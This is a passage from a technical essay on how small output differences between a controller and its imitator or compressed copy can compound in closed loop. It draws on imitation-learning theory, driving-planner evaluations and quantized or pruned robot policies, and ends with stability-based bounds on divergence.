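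Rounding the outputs to a grid would make exact matches possible, but it introduces an error that can also compound. Measuring the average distance between the outputs instead gives a useful bound if the imitator's loop is incrementally stable, but recordings of the expert's loop don't establish this stability.

### Exponential growth on a stable plant

In that paper, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie proved that compounding error can be exponential in the horizon even under conditions that look favourable. Their Theorem 1 concerns a family of smooth, deterministic plants and experts. Each plant is incrementally stable both without control and in closed loop with its expert. The learner receives n noiseless recordings of H steps each, but it does not know the plant and cannot experiment on it. It must return a smooth function of the current state, and may add random noise that does not depend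 on the state.

Let r be the recorded-data error that a good algorithm is certain to achieve on this family with n recordings, up to a constant factor. The theorem states that whatever algorithm the learner uses, for at least one plant and expert in the family the imitator's expected extra cost is at least a constant times

1.05^H · r,

until it reaches a ceiling that depends on how steep and how sharply curved the imitator may be. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200. If r falls as 1/n, which is one of the cases the theorem covers, then every 14 additional steps double the number of recordings needed to keep this lower bound from rising.

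The result holds however the algorithm uses the recordings, so it also covers methods that infer the expert's goals or are given the cost function, provided they do not run the plant. It concerns the worst case in a family of systems constructed for the proof, so it does not imply exponential growth on an ordinary stable plant.

#### Two plants with the same recordings

The proof starts from two linear plants with an adjustable parameter μ. Here we set μ = 1/2 and write the state as (y, z) and the command as (u, v). The first plant, A₁, is

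y(t+1) = 1.5·y(t) + 0.75·z(t) + u(t) and z(t+1) = −0.75·y(t) + v(t).

The second plant, A₂, is

y(t+1) = −0.875·y(t) + 0.75·z(t) + u(t) and z(t+1) = v(t).

The expert for A₁ is K₁, which returns u = −1.5y − 0.75z and v = 0.75y. The expert for A₂ is K₂, which returns u = 0.875y − 0.75z and v = 0. Each expert brings every state of its own plant to zero in one step.

All the recordings start with y = 0. When y = 0, both experts return u = −0.75z and v = 0, and the states of both plants go to zero and stay there. The recordings from A₁ with K₁ are therefore identical to those from A₂ with K₂. The two controllers agree exactly on the recorded states, but at y = 1 their commands differ by about 2.5 in the Euclidean norm.

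| Plant | Controller K₁ | Controller K₂ | No control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | zero in one step | y grows 2.375-fold per step | errors fade |
| A₂ | y grows 2.375-fold per step and changes sign | zero in one step | errors fade |

Suppose the true plant is A₁ and the learner returns K₂. If the run starts exactly on the recorded line, nothing goes wrong. If y starts at one millionth, it grows to about 1 after 16 steps. With K₁, the same error disappears after one step, and without control it never exceeds 1.7 millionths.

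A compromise between K₁ and K₂ does not help, because no linear controller both matches the recordings and stabilizes both plants. Any linear controller that matches the recordings has the form u = a·y − 0.75z for some number a. It multiplies y by 1.5 + a on the first plant and by a − 0.875 on the second. These factors differ by 2.375, so at least one has an absolute value of 1.1875 or more, and the loop is unstable on that plant. Applying no control is safe on both plants, but the output is then wrong by 0.75z on the recorded states.

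#### Where the first error comes from

This pair alone would not prove the theorem, because an imitator can learn a linear controller exactly from noiseless recordings and would then never leave the recorded line. Simchowitz and colleagues therefore added a second region of states, away from zero, where the expert's output is a nonlinear function that the imitator can only approximate. Half of the runs start there. The expert goes from this region to zero in one step, but the imitator lands with a small error in y. From then on the linear plant applies, and the recordings contain nothing about how to correct an error in y.

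The restriction to smooth functions of the current state also matters. In the single-state plant x(t+1) = s·1.5·x(t) + u(t), s is either 1 or −1, and the learner does not know which. A controller with one fixed slope k multiplies the state by 1.5 + k or −1.5 + k at each step, so for at least one sign of s the state grows by a factor of at least 1.5. But a controller that alternates between −1.5x and 1.5x brings the state to zero within two steps for either sign. If the first command has the wrong sign, it triples the size of the state, and the second command then brings the state to zero. A controller with memory can do equally well by working out s from the effect of its first command.

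#### What knowledge of the plant changes

A learner who knows that the plant is A₁ can calculate the eigenvalues of both candidate loops. They are 0 and 0 with K₁, but 2.375 and 0 with K₂, so the learner can reject K₂ without further recordings. Simchowitz and colleagues note that, in general, a learner who knows the plant can avoid compounding error by considering only controllers that stabilise it, although the search may take a lot of computation. The exponential growth arises because an expert stabilises the actual plant but not every plant that would have produced the same recordings.

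The owner of a compressed controller often has a model of the plant, in which case the theorem does not apply to what the owner could find out. But comparing outputs on recorded states does not use that model. In the linear example, the measured difference is exactly zero whether or not the second loop is stable.

#### When the plant may be unstable

Theorem 4 drops the assumption that the plant is stable without control, but still assumes that it is stable under the expert's control. The growth factor over H steps rises to 2^H, about a million for 20 steps, until the error reaches a fixed ceiling. The theorem applies to any imitator, so alternation, randomness and memory cannot prevent this growth in the worst case. The plant needs enough state variables, but the required number grows only with the logarithm of the horizon. By the theorem's formula, 30 are enough for 20 steps and 43 for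 100.

### Falling validation loss, rising cost

Simchowitz and colleagues also built a four-variable version of their stable plant and trained networks on 8,192 expert trajectories. They used μ = 1/8, which slows the growth. The expert keeps the state at zero in one direction throughout, so they scored each run by its largest deviation in that direction. They tested each method from 80 starting states, with runs of up to 32 steps.

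During one training run of ordinary behaviour cloning, the validation loss fell while the network got worse at controlling the system. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was one of the worst controllers. The validation states came from the expert, so closer agreement with the expert on those states did not prevent larger errors on others.

Random commands caused larger deviations at first, but these did not accumulate, and over longer runs random commands did better than every learned controller. This was possible because the plant returns to zero by itself and the cost function measured only one direction of the state. The result shows that feedback from the learned networks caused the growth in deviations, since the plant was stable without them.

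### Recordings that cover more states

One remedy is to record states that vary in every direction. Theorem 5 in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* assumes the expert's states are well spread, meaning roughly that their probability density changes only gradually from place to place. If the expert's loop is also incrementally stable and both controllers are smooth, the imitator's extra cost is at most proportional to H times the error on the recorded data, plus a term for states near the edge of the covered region. The plant does not need to be stable on its own.

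The recordings in the linear example fail this condition because they all lie on the line y = 0. If some of them started at y = 0.1, the commands of K₁ and K₂ there would differ by about 0.25, and a learner could tell the two controllers apart. For smooth controllers, spread-out recordings therefore limit the slope error as well as the output error.

#### Noise during collection

Well-run machines tend to repeat nearly the same trajectories, so the spread in recorded states may have to be created on purpose. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simple method for doing this. In some of the recorded runs, the method adds a small random amount to each command before the plant receives it. The recording keeps the expert's intended command, so the imitator learns how the expert responds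 to the displaced states without learning the noise.

Let σ be the size of the noise, and let half of the runs be noisy and half clean. Their Theorem 2 states that the squared error of the imitator's trajectory, summed over T steps, is at most a constant times

(T/σ²) × the squared recorded-data error on the mixture.

More noise improves this bound, but σ must stay below a limit set by the curvature of the plant and the controllers. The theorem assumes that the plant and the controllers are smooth and that the expert's loop is incrementally stable. The plant itself may be unstable, and in that case no algorithm can succeed with ordinary recordings alone.

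The noise does not have to move the state in every direction, because an imitator's errors enter the plant the same way the noise does, through the imitator's commands. The errors therefore grow slowly in directions that noisy commands hardly affect.

The clean runs are needed because noise shifts the average trajectory of a nonlinear plant. Zhang and colleagues proved that with noisy runs alone, an error proportional to σ⁴ can remain no matter how many runs are recorded. They also tested which command to record, using a simulated running robot with six commands that each range from −1 to 1. With noise of about 0.4 per command, an imitator trained on the noisy commands failed badly, but one trained on the intended commands performed better than one trained without noise.

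Noise is easy to add when the expert is a program running in a simulator. It may be harder to accept on real hardware, and the researchers note that it may not suit very dexterous robots.

### Several commands from one observation

Another remedy, action chunking, changes the imitator instead of the recordings. The network predicts a sequence of commands from one observation, and the plant receives several of them before the network gets a new observation. Within a chunk, the imitator gets no feedback, so it cannot react to the effects of its own errors.

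The linear example shows why this can work. Suppose the plant is A₁ but the imitator uses K₂ and plans as if the plant were A₂. From any state, it expects its first command to bring the plant to zero, so every later command in the chunk is zero. That first command turns an error e in y into 2.375e, and then the plant is left to settle. After a chunk of ℓ commands, the error in y is

0.75^(ℓ−1) · (2.375 + 1.625·(ℓ − 1)) · e.

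For chunks of 3 commands this is 3.16e, and the loop is still unstable. It falls to 1.05e for 11 commands, 0.86e for 12 and 0.14e for 20, so the loop is stable with chunks of at least 12. The imitator still has the wrong gains and the wrong model of the plant, but the longer chunks give each error enough time to decay before the next one.

Theorem 1 of Zhang and colleagues generalises this. It bounds the squared trajectory error by a constant times the squared recorded-data error, and the constant does not depend on the horizon. The bound holds if the plant is incrementally stable without control, the chunks are long enough, and the imitator would stabilise some plant of the kind it plans for. The required chunk length grows logarithmically with the loop's constants and also grows as the plant's own contraction factor approaches 1.

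The plant must receive the whole chunk, because predicting many commands and using only the first does not change the feedback. The plant must also be stable without control. Chunking performed very badly on the simulated running robot, which lacks this stability. Robot arms often come closer to meeting this condition, because a fast inner controller moves the arm to each commanded position, and the imitator's plant includes that controller.

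#### Old observations instead of fewer decisions

In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) questioned how much of chunking's benefit comes from sending commands in blocks. They compared chunking with a delayed controller, which chooses a new command at every step, but using an observation from k steps earlier.

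The theorems assume that changing the state and command changes the next state by at most the sum of the two changes, and that a controller's commands differ by at most as much as its observations. With a fresh observation at every step, a gap can double each step, growing by a factor of up to 2^H over a run of H steps. When the controller issues commands in chunks of k, every command in a chunk depends on the observation at its start. Each command therefore adds at most the gap at that point, so the gap grows at most (k + 1)-fold per chunk, or (k + 1)^(H/k) over the run. For 100 steps, 2^H is about 10³⁰, while chunks of 20 give about 4 million and chunks of 50 give 2,601. The delayed controller has the same upper bound as the chunked one, because older states have had less time to accumulate errors and so are closer to the recorded ones. The delay only helps if the imitator can still predict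 the expert's command well from an old observation.

Across 90 simulated manipulation tasks, the average success rate was 68.9 percent for one-step control, 89.2 percent for chunking and 94.0 percent for the delayed controller. On several tasks, one-step control and chunking had about the same validation error but very different success rates. Besides compounding error, one reason for such gaps is that the human demonstrators sometimes paused before changing direction, and a controller that receives only the current state has no information about how long a pause has lasted.

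Delay did not explain all of chunking's advantage either. On a difficult task that involves hanging up a tool, the success rates were 28.0 percent for one-step control, 51.6 percent for delay and 75.2 percent for chunking. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the rest of the advantage to combining predictions from observations of different ages. When they chose the delay at random at each step, the success rate rose to 71.8 percent.

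#### Does the plant absorb the errors?

*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) tested the premise that the plant shrinks small errors by itself. In twelve simulated manipulation tasks, Goyal added a random error to one movement command, replayed the following commands unchanged, and measured how the gap from the undisturbed run changed over 24 steps. A state counted as stable if the gap at least halved according to the fitted trend, and as unstable if it at least doubled. At most 5.5 percent of states were stable and between 3 and 31 percent were unstable, depending on the task and the source of the states; most fell in between.

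The share of states that count as unstable depends heavily on how many steps are measured. Over 8 steps, it was between 40 and 85 percent, because gaps typically grew quickly at first and then levelled off. Letting the network replan at every step rarely made a growing gap shrink.

These results do not refute the chunking theorem, because incremental stability allows a gap to grow before it fades. On the stable plant A₁, an error in y is still larger than its initial size after seven steps. A plant that shrank every gap by 2 percent per step would still have 62 percent of it left after 24 steps, which would put the plant in Goyal's middle group. But the theorem assumes that gaps eventually fade, so gaps that level off without shrinking make it doubtful that the theorem explains why chunking succeeds on these tasks. The study is a single-author preprint. It follows only one error at a time,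 so it does not measure how errors from successive chunks add up.

### Asking the expert about the imitator's states

DAgger, short for data aggregation, collects the missing comparisons. As *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes it, researchers run the imitator, ask the expert for the right command at each state the imitator visited, add these answers to the training data and retrain the imitator. They repeat this until the states in the training data resemble those it reaches.

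In the heated room, the imitator's first run would already reach 20.03 °C, where it supplies 2.12 degrees and the original would supply 1.98. Within a few more steps, the original's outputs would show that the imitator's output rises where it should fall. In the linear example, a single output at a state with nonzero y is enough to distinguish K₁ from K₂.

DAgger needs an expert who can supply an action in any state, including states the expert would never have entered. It also needs a safe way to run an imitator that may still perform poorly. Zhang and colleagues found that adding noise during data collection, without running the imitator at that stage, did about as well as DAgger on the simulated running robot. On a simulated humanoid, DAgger sometimes did worse, because the early imitators performed so badly that the states they reached were of little use for training.

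An expert is easy to query at new states when it is itself a network, a lookup table or an optimisation program. The owner of a compressed network usually still has the original, and can therefore compare the two at states outside the original's trajectories. Simulating the system under the compressed network's control and evaluating both networks at the states it visits measures the output difference that enters the error recursion.

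## Output error and closed-loop performance in driving and robotics

Running a controller takes far longer than comparing its outputs with recordings, and on a public road it can be dangerous, so engineers often use error on recorded data to predict how well a controller will perform. Driving researchers have tested this practice for years. In open-loop evaluation, they give a planner recorded situations and score its output against what the human driver did next. In closed-loop evaluation, the planner drives a simulated car, so each output changes its next input. "Open-loop" here describes the test, not the planner, which responds to its input in both cases.

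### Driving planners

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 networks to steer a car from camera images in the CARLA simulator, while a program with access to the simulation's full state controlled the throttle and brake. The networks differed in their training data, size and training method. At several stages of training, each network attempted 25 drives in a town and weather absent from its training data. The correlation between the networks' success rates on these drives and their mean squared steering errors on recordings of expert driving was only 0.39 in absolute value, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation.

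That figure covers only the half of the networks with the lowest errors. Leaving out the worst half narrows the range of errors and probably weakens the correlation, but choosing among fairly good networks is the more realistic task. Two networks had the same error in the new town, 0.0066, yet one completed 1 of its 25 drives and the other 14. In another pair with similar errors, one network crashed on every drive, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction, and a large but brief error barely changes the average.

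The correlation rose to 0.54 when the recordings included deliberate steering disturbances, and to 0.77 when they came from three cameras, two of them facing 30 degrees to the sides. The error was more informative when it covered views the expert rarely had, as the theory of compounding error would suggest. Changing the error measure also helped. In twelve comparisons, the network with the lowest squared error drove best six times, while the network whose steering was least often off by more than a tenth of the expert's angle drove best ten times.

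#### Output that never reaches the car

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, found that open-loop and closed-loop scores can move in opposite directions. They tested planners on 1,118 scenarios in nuPlan, a simulator based on 1,300 hours of real driving. Both scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. The closed-loop scores below come from simulations in which the other cars react to the planner's car.

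| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| IDM, a rule-based car-following model | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Open, a small learned network | 86 | 54 |
| PDM-Closed, which simulates 15 candidate plans and picks the best | 42 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid, which adds a learned correction to PDM-Closed | 84 | 92 |
| Replay of the human driver's trajectory | 100 | 80 |

PDM-Hybrid scores twice as high as PDM-Closed in open loop but drives no better. Each planner returns a trajectory for the next eight seconds, but nuPlan's steering and speed controller uses only the first two seconds before the planner makes a new one. PDM-Hybrid changes PDM-Closed's trajectory only after those two seconds, so the improvement is entirely in outputs that never affect the car.

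IDM loses open-loop points partly because it may choose a different lane from the human driver, even if it drives safely in that lane. Replaying the human's trajectory gives a perfect open-loop score but only 80 in closed loop. The replay scores 94 when the other cars follow their recorded paths, so most of the shortfall comes from failing to respond to other cars.

These planners differ in many ways, but Dauner and colleagues also compared two versions of IDM that differed only in maximum acceleration. Lowering it from 1.0 to 0.1 metres per second squared raised the open-loop score from 38 to 48 but reduced the closed-loop score from 77 to 54. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), a paper on the nuPlan benchmark, warns that the simulated traffic may favour IDM because the other cars follow a similar model. That similarity cannot explain all of IDM's advantage, since IDM also outscored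 PDM-Open by 76 to 50 when the traffic followed recorded paths.

#### Recent correlations

Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, tested 82 variants of one driving model on 36 CARLA routes that averaged 1.5 kilometres. They measured performance with the simulator's Driving Score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for collisions and other infractions. Two error measures that had correlated at about 0.65 with success in the 2018 study correlated at 0.22 and 0.56 with the Driving Score.

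Aich and colleagues obtained a correlation of 0.69 by giving more weight to errors on inputs where the network is uncertain. To estimate the uncertainty, they switch off random units in the network and measure how much its predictions vary. They also optimised how the measure combines different errors, and if they used the same 82 variants for this, 0.69 may be too high. Some variants drove with 10 to 30 percent of certain units switched off, and including such damaged networks can raise a correlation by widening the range of performance.

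In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for different planners. For seven planners, they report a rank correlation of −0.36 (p = 0.43) between the distance error and the Driving Score, but recalculating it from the seven pairs they list gives about −0.14. They correctly conclude that there is no significant correlation. However, with a sample of seven, a rank correlation is significant only if its size is about 0.79 or more, so the data cannot rule out a moderate relationship.

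For eight planners, Wang and colleagues found a much stronger rank correlation, 0.90, between the Driving Score and the score from the NAVSIM benchmark. NAVSIM also uses recorded situations, but it checks whether a car following the four-second plan would collide, leave the road or make enough progress. It therefore scores some consequences of the output, which may explain why it predicts the Driving Score better than distance from the human driver's path does.

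The 0.90 may not hold among versions of the same planner. The planners in the sample differ in network size, sensors and training data, and a planner with better training may do well on both tests for that reason alone. *iPad* (2025) compares 20 training checkpoints of each of two versions of one planner, and reports that open-loop collision scores correlated negatively with closed-loop driving performance. But Wang and colleagues cite a Waymo study in which closed-loop failures followed a power law with open-loop loss within one family of networks, though not across families.

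Large differences in output error can still indicate differences in closed-loop performance. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the planner with the largest distance error also performed worst of the five at driving, although the planner with the smallest error did not perform best.

A weak correlation between output error and closed-loop driving performance does not prove that small errors grow. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, gives four reasons why open-loop and closed-loop evaluations disagree. A planner in control of the car reaches states the human driver did not, distance error penalises acceptable alternatives to the human's path, recorded traffic does not react to the planner, and closed-loop results depend on the simulator and the low-level controller. Only the first reason involves a planner's output changing its later inputs.

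### A policy and its compressed copy

Comparing a controller with its compressed copy removes differences in training and architecture. It also measures error against the original's own output rather than one human's choice among several good ones. Several groups have made this comparison for vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements.

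In *LoopQ*, Bukhari, Almgren and Ali-Eldin (2026) ran more than 180,000 simulated episodes with four such models and their quantized versions. They used LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, and LIBERO-plus, which makes the tasks harder by changing the camera angle, lighting, wording or layout. For the model π0.5, they measured the action error as the size of the difference between the two versions' commands relative to the size of the original model's commands. The model generates its commands from random noise, so they gave both versions the same noise as well as the same images.

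| Quantized version of π0.5 | Action error | Change in success on LIBERO | Change in success on LIBERO-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rounding, 8 bits | 0.2% | +0.2 points | +1.1 points |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 2.2% | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| Plain rounding, 4 bits | 2.5% | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| ActQuant, 4 bits | 3.3% | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 3.6% | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| ActQuant, 3 bits | 8.8% | −2.5 | −5.3 |

GPTQ, AWQ and ActQuant are methods for choosing the rounded weights. Each version of the network ran 2,000 episodes on LIBERO and about as many on LIBERO-plus, enough to detect differences of roughly 2 percentage points in success rate. The original network succeeded in about 97 percent of the LIBERO episodes.

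Bukhari and colleagues conclude that action error does not predict success. The table supports this for errors below 4 percent, which varied almost twentyfold with no measurable effect on LIBERO results. But the version with the largest error also lost the most. The same happened with GR00T, another of the four models. One 4-bit version had an action error of 15 percent, at least nine times that of the others. It lost nothing measurable on LIBERO but lost 4.2 points on LIBERO-plus, where the others lost at most 0.6. A large action error was therefore a reasonable warning, although the standard tasks were too easy to confirm it.

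The contrast between AWQ and 4-bit ActQuant is inexact because the 2.3-point loss is near the limit of what the tests could detect and the ActQuant versions ran on different software. Bukhari and colleagues compared those versions with the original model on the same software, which was necessary because the software alone affected the scores. The unquantized π0.5 scored 86.6 percent on LIBERO-plus with one program and 82.9 percent with the other, with identical weights. About half of this gap may arise because one program reuses the same random noise for every decision, so the robot can repeat an unsuccessful movement.

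The action errors were also measured on very few images, only six for GR00T. In a separate check of π0.5 on 16 images, a single image raised the average error of 4-bit rounding to 12 percent, while the median was 2 percent. In simulation, one image caused a number inside the AWQ version to exceed its format's largest value. With one way of running the model, this crashed the program and 68 episodes counted as failures, which reduced success on one group of tasks to 84.4 percent. The crash could not have been predicted from the average action error of 3.6 percent.

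#### From 93.5 percent to 1.5 percent

Larger action errors can make a robot unable to do its task. In *VLAQuantBench*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) quantized different sets of layers in the part of π0.5 that generates movements, using four bits for both the weights and the values passed between layers. They measured each version's average error in the executed commands on 20 recorded trajectories, then ran each version for 200 episodes.

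| Quantized layers | Average command error | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.0% |
| 72 attention layers | 0.012 | 98.0% |
| 36 normalisation layers | 0.037 | 93.5% |
| All 167 layers | 0.089 | 70.5% |
| 131 layers | 0.089 | 78.5% |
| The 72 and the 36 together | 0.125 | 1.5% |
| 162 layers | 0.129 | 26.5% |
| 126 layers | 0.138 | 7.0% |

Here the command error predicts success quite well, with a rank correlation of about −0.9 across the seven quantized versions, although the versions share many layers and are not independent. Success fell steeply, from 93.5 to 1.5 percent, when the error slightly more than tripled. But the prediction is imprecise, since versions with errors of 0.125 and 0.129 succeeded in 1.5 and 26.5 percent of episodes, respectively.

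The direction of the error may explain some of the remaining differences. The three versions with the lowest success shifted the gripper command by 0.05 to 0.07 on average, while all the others shifted it by less than 0.02. A constant shift can accumulate because there are no changes of sign to partly cancel it. However, Xu and colleagues do not establish that this caused the lower success. When Codevilla and colleagues added up steering errors over successive steps, the sum did not predict driving performance any better.

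The combined version's large error appeared even on identical images, so feedback did not create it. Quantizing either of its two groups of layers alone caused only a small error, but quantizing both typically caused nearly three times the sum of the separate errors. Quantizing more layers reduced the error again. Testing the parts of a network separately can therefore give a misleading estimate of the output error, even before the robot moves. The effect also depends on the quantization method. After calibration on two recorded episodes, the combined version succeeded in 97.5 percent of episodes.

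#### Pruned copies

Pruning can do more damage than quantization. *Don't Run with Scissors* (2025) reports that pruning methods that work well on language models cause the success rates of robot policies to collapse almost completely. The number of weights removed is a poor predictor of the damage. In *Revisiting Parameter Redundancy in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), three ways of pruning the same layers by 20 percent resulted in success rates of 1.5, 12.2 and 76.3 percent, compared with 84.7 percent for the original model.

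A layer's effect on the output is a better guide to whether it can be deleted. *AutoPruner* (2026) ranks layers by how much they affect the robot's actions. Deleting the eight layers with the least effect left the success rate at 85.8 percent, while deleting a different block of eight left it at 13.8 percent.

Further training on recorded data can repair much of the damage from pruning. In *Recovering Aggressively Pruned Vision-Language-Action Models with Offline Hidden-State Distillation* (2026), a copy reduced by 63 percent succeeded in only 0.8 percent of episodes. After training on recorded data to reproduce the original's internal values, without practice in the simulator, it succeeded in 89.7 percent, compared with 93.2 percent for the original. On LIBERO-plus, however, three pruned copies that went through the same recovery scored 63.4, 58.6 and 50.1 percent, depending on which weights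 the researchers had kept.

### Success is not the same as staying close

None of these success rates measures the divergence between the original's loop and the copy's. Two robot arms putting a cup on a plate can take paths 10 centimetres apart and both succeed, but when the task is to insert a peg, a difference of a few millimetres can decide whether the arm succeeds. An unchanged success rate may therefore mean either that the states stayed close or that the task tolerated a large divergence.

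The success rate can also stay the same while different episodes fail. Bukhari and colleagues ran identical model files on three types of processor, whose arithmetic can differ slightly. The overall success rates hardly changed, but between 1 and 10 percent of episodes, depending on the model, had a different outcome. A stable average success rate therefore does not mean that a particular run will end the same way.

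Changes outside the network can affect closed-loop performance without any output error. The π models use action chunking, and Xu and colleagues normally let the robot execute ten commands before it received new images. When the robot executed 50 with the same network, it succeeded less often. Longer chunks had helped imitation policies on stable plants, so the best chunk length depends on the control loop.

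Success in simulation may not carry over to a real robot either. π0.5 with four-bit weights and eight-bit activations did at least as well as the unquantized original on all four groups of simulated LIBERO tasks. Xu and colleagues also quantized a version of π0.5 trained for a real Franka robot arm. In the same format, the arm picked up an object in 11 of 50 attempts, compared with 40 of 50 when the weights also had eight bits. The tasks and training differed from those in simulation, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the physical robot.

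## Conditions under which output closeness does bound the divergence

The two thermostats in the heated room always differ by 0.1 degrees, and the room temperatures they produce never differ by more than 0.17 °C. A similar bound holds for other plants if the effects of disturbances on the first loop fade fast enough and the two controllers are ε-close at every state the loops reach.

### The copy as the original plus a disturbance

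Let K₁ be the original controller and K₂ the copy. At each state x₂(t) that the copy's loop visits, let e(t) be the difference between their outputs, so that

K₂(x₂(t)) = K₁(x₂(t)) + e(t).

The copy's loop is therefore the original loop with a disturbance e(t) added to each command. If the controllers are ε-close at x₂(t), the disturbance is no larger than ε.

Now take two runs of the original loop, one with disturbances v(t) and the other with disturbances w(t), and let D(t) be the distance between their states. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* defines a strong form of incremental stability for this situation. The loop is exponentially incrementally input-to-state stable if there are numbers C ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1 such that, for every pair of runs,

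D(t) ≤ C·ρ^t·D(0) + C·(ρ^(t−1)·‖v(0) − w(0)‖ + … + ‖v(t−1) − w(t−1)‖).

The first term bounds what remains of an initial gap. The others bound the effect of each disturbance. That bound starts at C times the disturbance's size and shrinks by the contraction factor ρ at every step. If C is above 1, a gap can grow for a while before it shrinks.

To compare the two controllers, let one run have no disturbances and let the other have the disturbances e(t). Both start from the same state, so D(0) is 0, and

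d(t) ≤ C·ε·(1 + ρ + … + ρ^(t−1)) < C·ε/(1 − ρ).

This bound holds for all time and is proportional to ε. In the heated room, where C is 1 and ρ is 0.4, the bound equals the value the gap approaches.

Trajectories of the two loops that start from the same state stay within Cε/(1 − ρ) of each other, so the bound also gives the distance ζ that Habeeb and colleagues need to transfer a safety proof.

### An error budget

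If the old reachable sets keep a safety margin of m from the unsafe states, the bound is at most m when

ε ≤ m·(1 − ρ)/C.

With C = 2, ρ = 0.95 and a margin of 0.1, the two outputs may differ by at most 0.0025. The table keeps C and the margin fixed and varies the contraction factor.

| Contraction factor ρ | Steps for an effect to halve | Largest permitted ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.025 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 0.005 |
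| 0.95 | 14 | 0.0025 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 0.0005 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 0.00005 |

When ρ is near 1, even small output errors can add up to a large divergence, because the effects of many past errors are still present. The worst case is a copy whose error always pushes the state in the same direction. If the errors keep changing sign, they partly cancel, and the true divergence can be far below the bound.

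The copy's errors can also be concentrated in a few steps. With C = 2 and ρ = 0.95, a single error of 0.05 uses the whole margin of 0.1, as does a permanent error of 0.0025. One 0.05 error in 1,000 steps would add only 0.00005 to the average error.

The bound can be very loose when time steps are short. For the rocket with the controller u = v − p and a copy that always returns 2 more, C is about 2.03 and ρ about 0.999, so the bound is about 4,000, while the true divergence never exceeds 2.02. This is partly because the definition uses the same C for gaps in the state and for disturbances of the command, although one unit of command changes the rocket's speed by only 0.1. With a separate constant of 0.1 for commands, the bound falls to about 200, which is still a hundred times too large but, unlike the step-by-step formula, does not grow with time.

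### How the two premises fail

The derivation requires the original loop to be incrementally stable and the controllers to be ε-close on a region that neither trajectory leaves.

Many useful loops do not meet the first premise. If a loop has two stable resting points, as the two-valley plant does, two runs that settle at different points never converge, so the loop is not incrementally stable on any region that contains both. A walking robot can also fail to meet the premise, because a push that puts it half a step ahead may leave it half a step ahead an hour later, even if it has fully recovered its balance. Loops with discrete actions or contact fail to meet it at their thresholds, where a tiny disturbance can have a large effect, so no finite C is large enough.

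Even when a loop is incrementally stable, someone has to find C and ρ. Simulations can show that a proposed C is too small, but they cannot prove that it is large enough for every pair of runs; that proof requires a model of the plant.

The second premise fails in the heated room with the imitator whose output rises when the room is above 20 °C. At the fourth step, the original's room is at 19.87 °C, 0.13 degrees below the edge of the region where the outputs were compared. The bound allows a gap of 0.16 degrees by then, so it does not rule out that the imitator's room has left the region, which it has.

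To prevent this, the comparison must cover a tube around the original's trajectories with a radius of at least Cε/(1 − ρ). The copy's state then stays inside the tube, because the bound holds at each step if the controllers were ε-close at all earlier steps. In the budget example, the tube has a radius of 0.1. Recorded states do not cover the whole tube, but a verification tool such as VeryDiff can check the outputs throughout it.

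### When the copy's own loop is the stable one

The same derivation applies with the two controllers' roles swapped. Let e′(t) = K₁(x₁(t)) − K₂(x₁(t)) be the difference between their outputs along the original's trajectory. The original loop is then the copy's loop with a disturbance e′(t). If the copy's loop is incrementally stable with constants C and ρ, and the outputs differ by at most ε on the states the original visits, the two trajectories stay within Cε/(1 − ρ) of each other.

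Lemma 2.1 of *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* is a version of this result for costs and average errors. It applies to a total cost made up of one cost per step, where each lies between 0 and 1 and changes by no more than the state and command do. If the copy's loop is incrementally stable and the copy has Lipschitz constant L, its expected extra cost is at most

(C/(1 − ρ))·(2 + L) × the recorded-data error,

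where the recorded-data error is the expected output difference on the expert's states, added up over all steps. With C = 2, ρ = 0.95 and L = 1, the multiplier is 120. If the average difference is 0.0001 per step, a run of 100 steps has an expected extra cost of at most 1.2, out of a possible 100.

The proof uses the total remaining cost if the plant receives some command now and the copy controls it from then on. In a stable loop the effect of the command fades, so changing it by a small amount changes the remaining cost by at most 120 times that amount. The lemma follows from adding up the changes in remaining cost from replacing the expert's command with the copy's at each state along the expert's trajectory.

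The two results therefore need different evidence.

| Loop that must be incrementally stable | States on which the outputs must be close |
|---|---|
| The original's | Those the copy's loop visits |
| The copy's | Those the original's loop visits |

The pairing follows from how the error recursion splits each new gap. The original loop carries the old gap forward if we measure the new output difference at the copy's state, and the copy's loop carries it forward if we measure that difference at the original's state.

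An owner usually has recordings of the states the original loop visited and good evidence that the loop is stable. These are one item from each row of the table, and together they do not bound the divergence. Both are available in the heated-room example, where the imitator still fails, and in the linear example, where two controllers agree exactly on the recordings but one destabilises the plant.

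The slope difference between the controllers can fill the gap. Suppose K₂ − K₁ has Lipschitz constant ℓ on the region. In two runs of the copy's loop, the disturbances then differ by at most ℓ times the distance between the states. Inserting this into the definition shows that the copy's loop is also incrementally stable, with the same C and a contraction factor of

ρ + C·ℓ,

provided that this number is below 1. With C = 2 and ρ = 0.95, ℓ must be below 0.025. For the heated-room imitator, ℓ is 1 above 20 °C, because its output rises by half a degree per degree there while the original's falls by half a degree. The sum is 0.4 + 1 = 1.4, which is the rate at which the excess heat actually grew.

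### What ordinary stability gives instead

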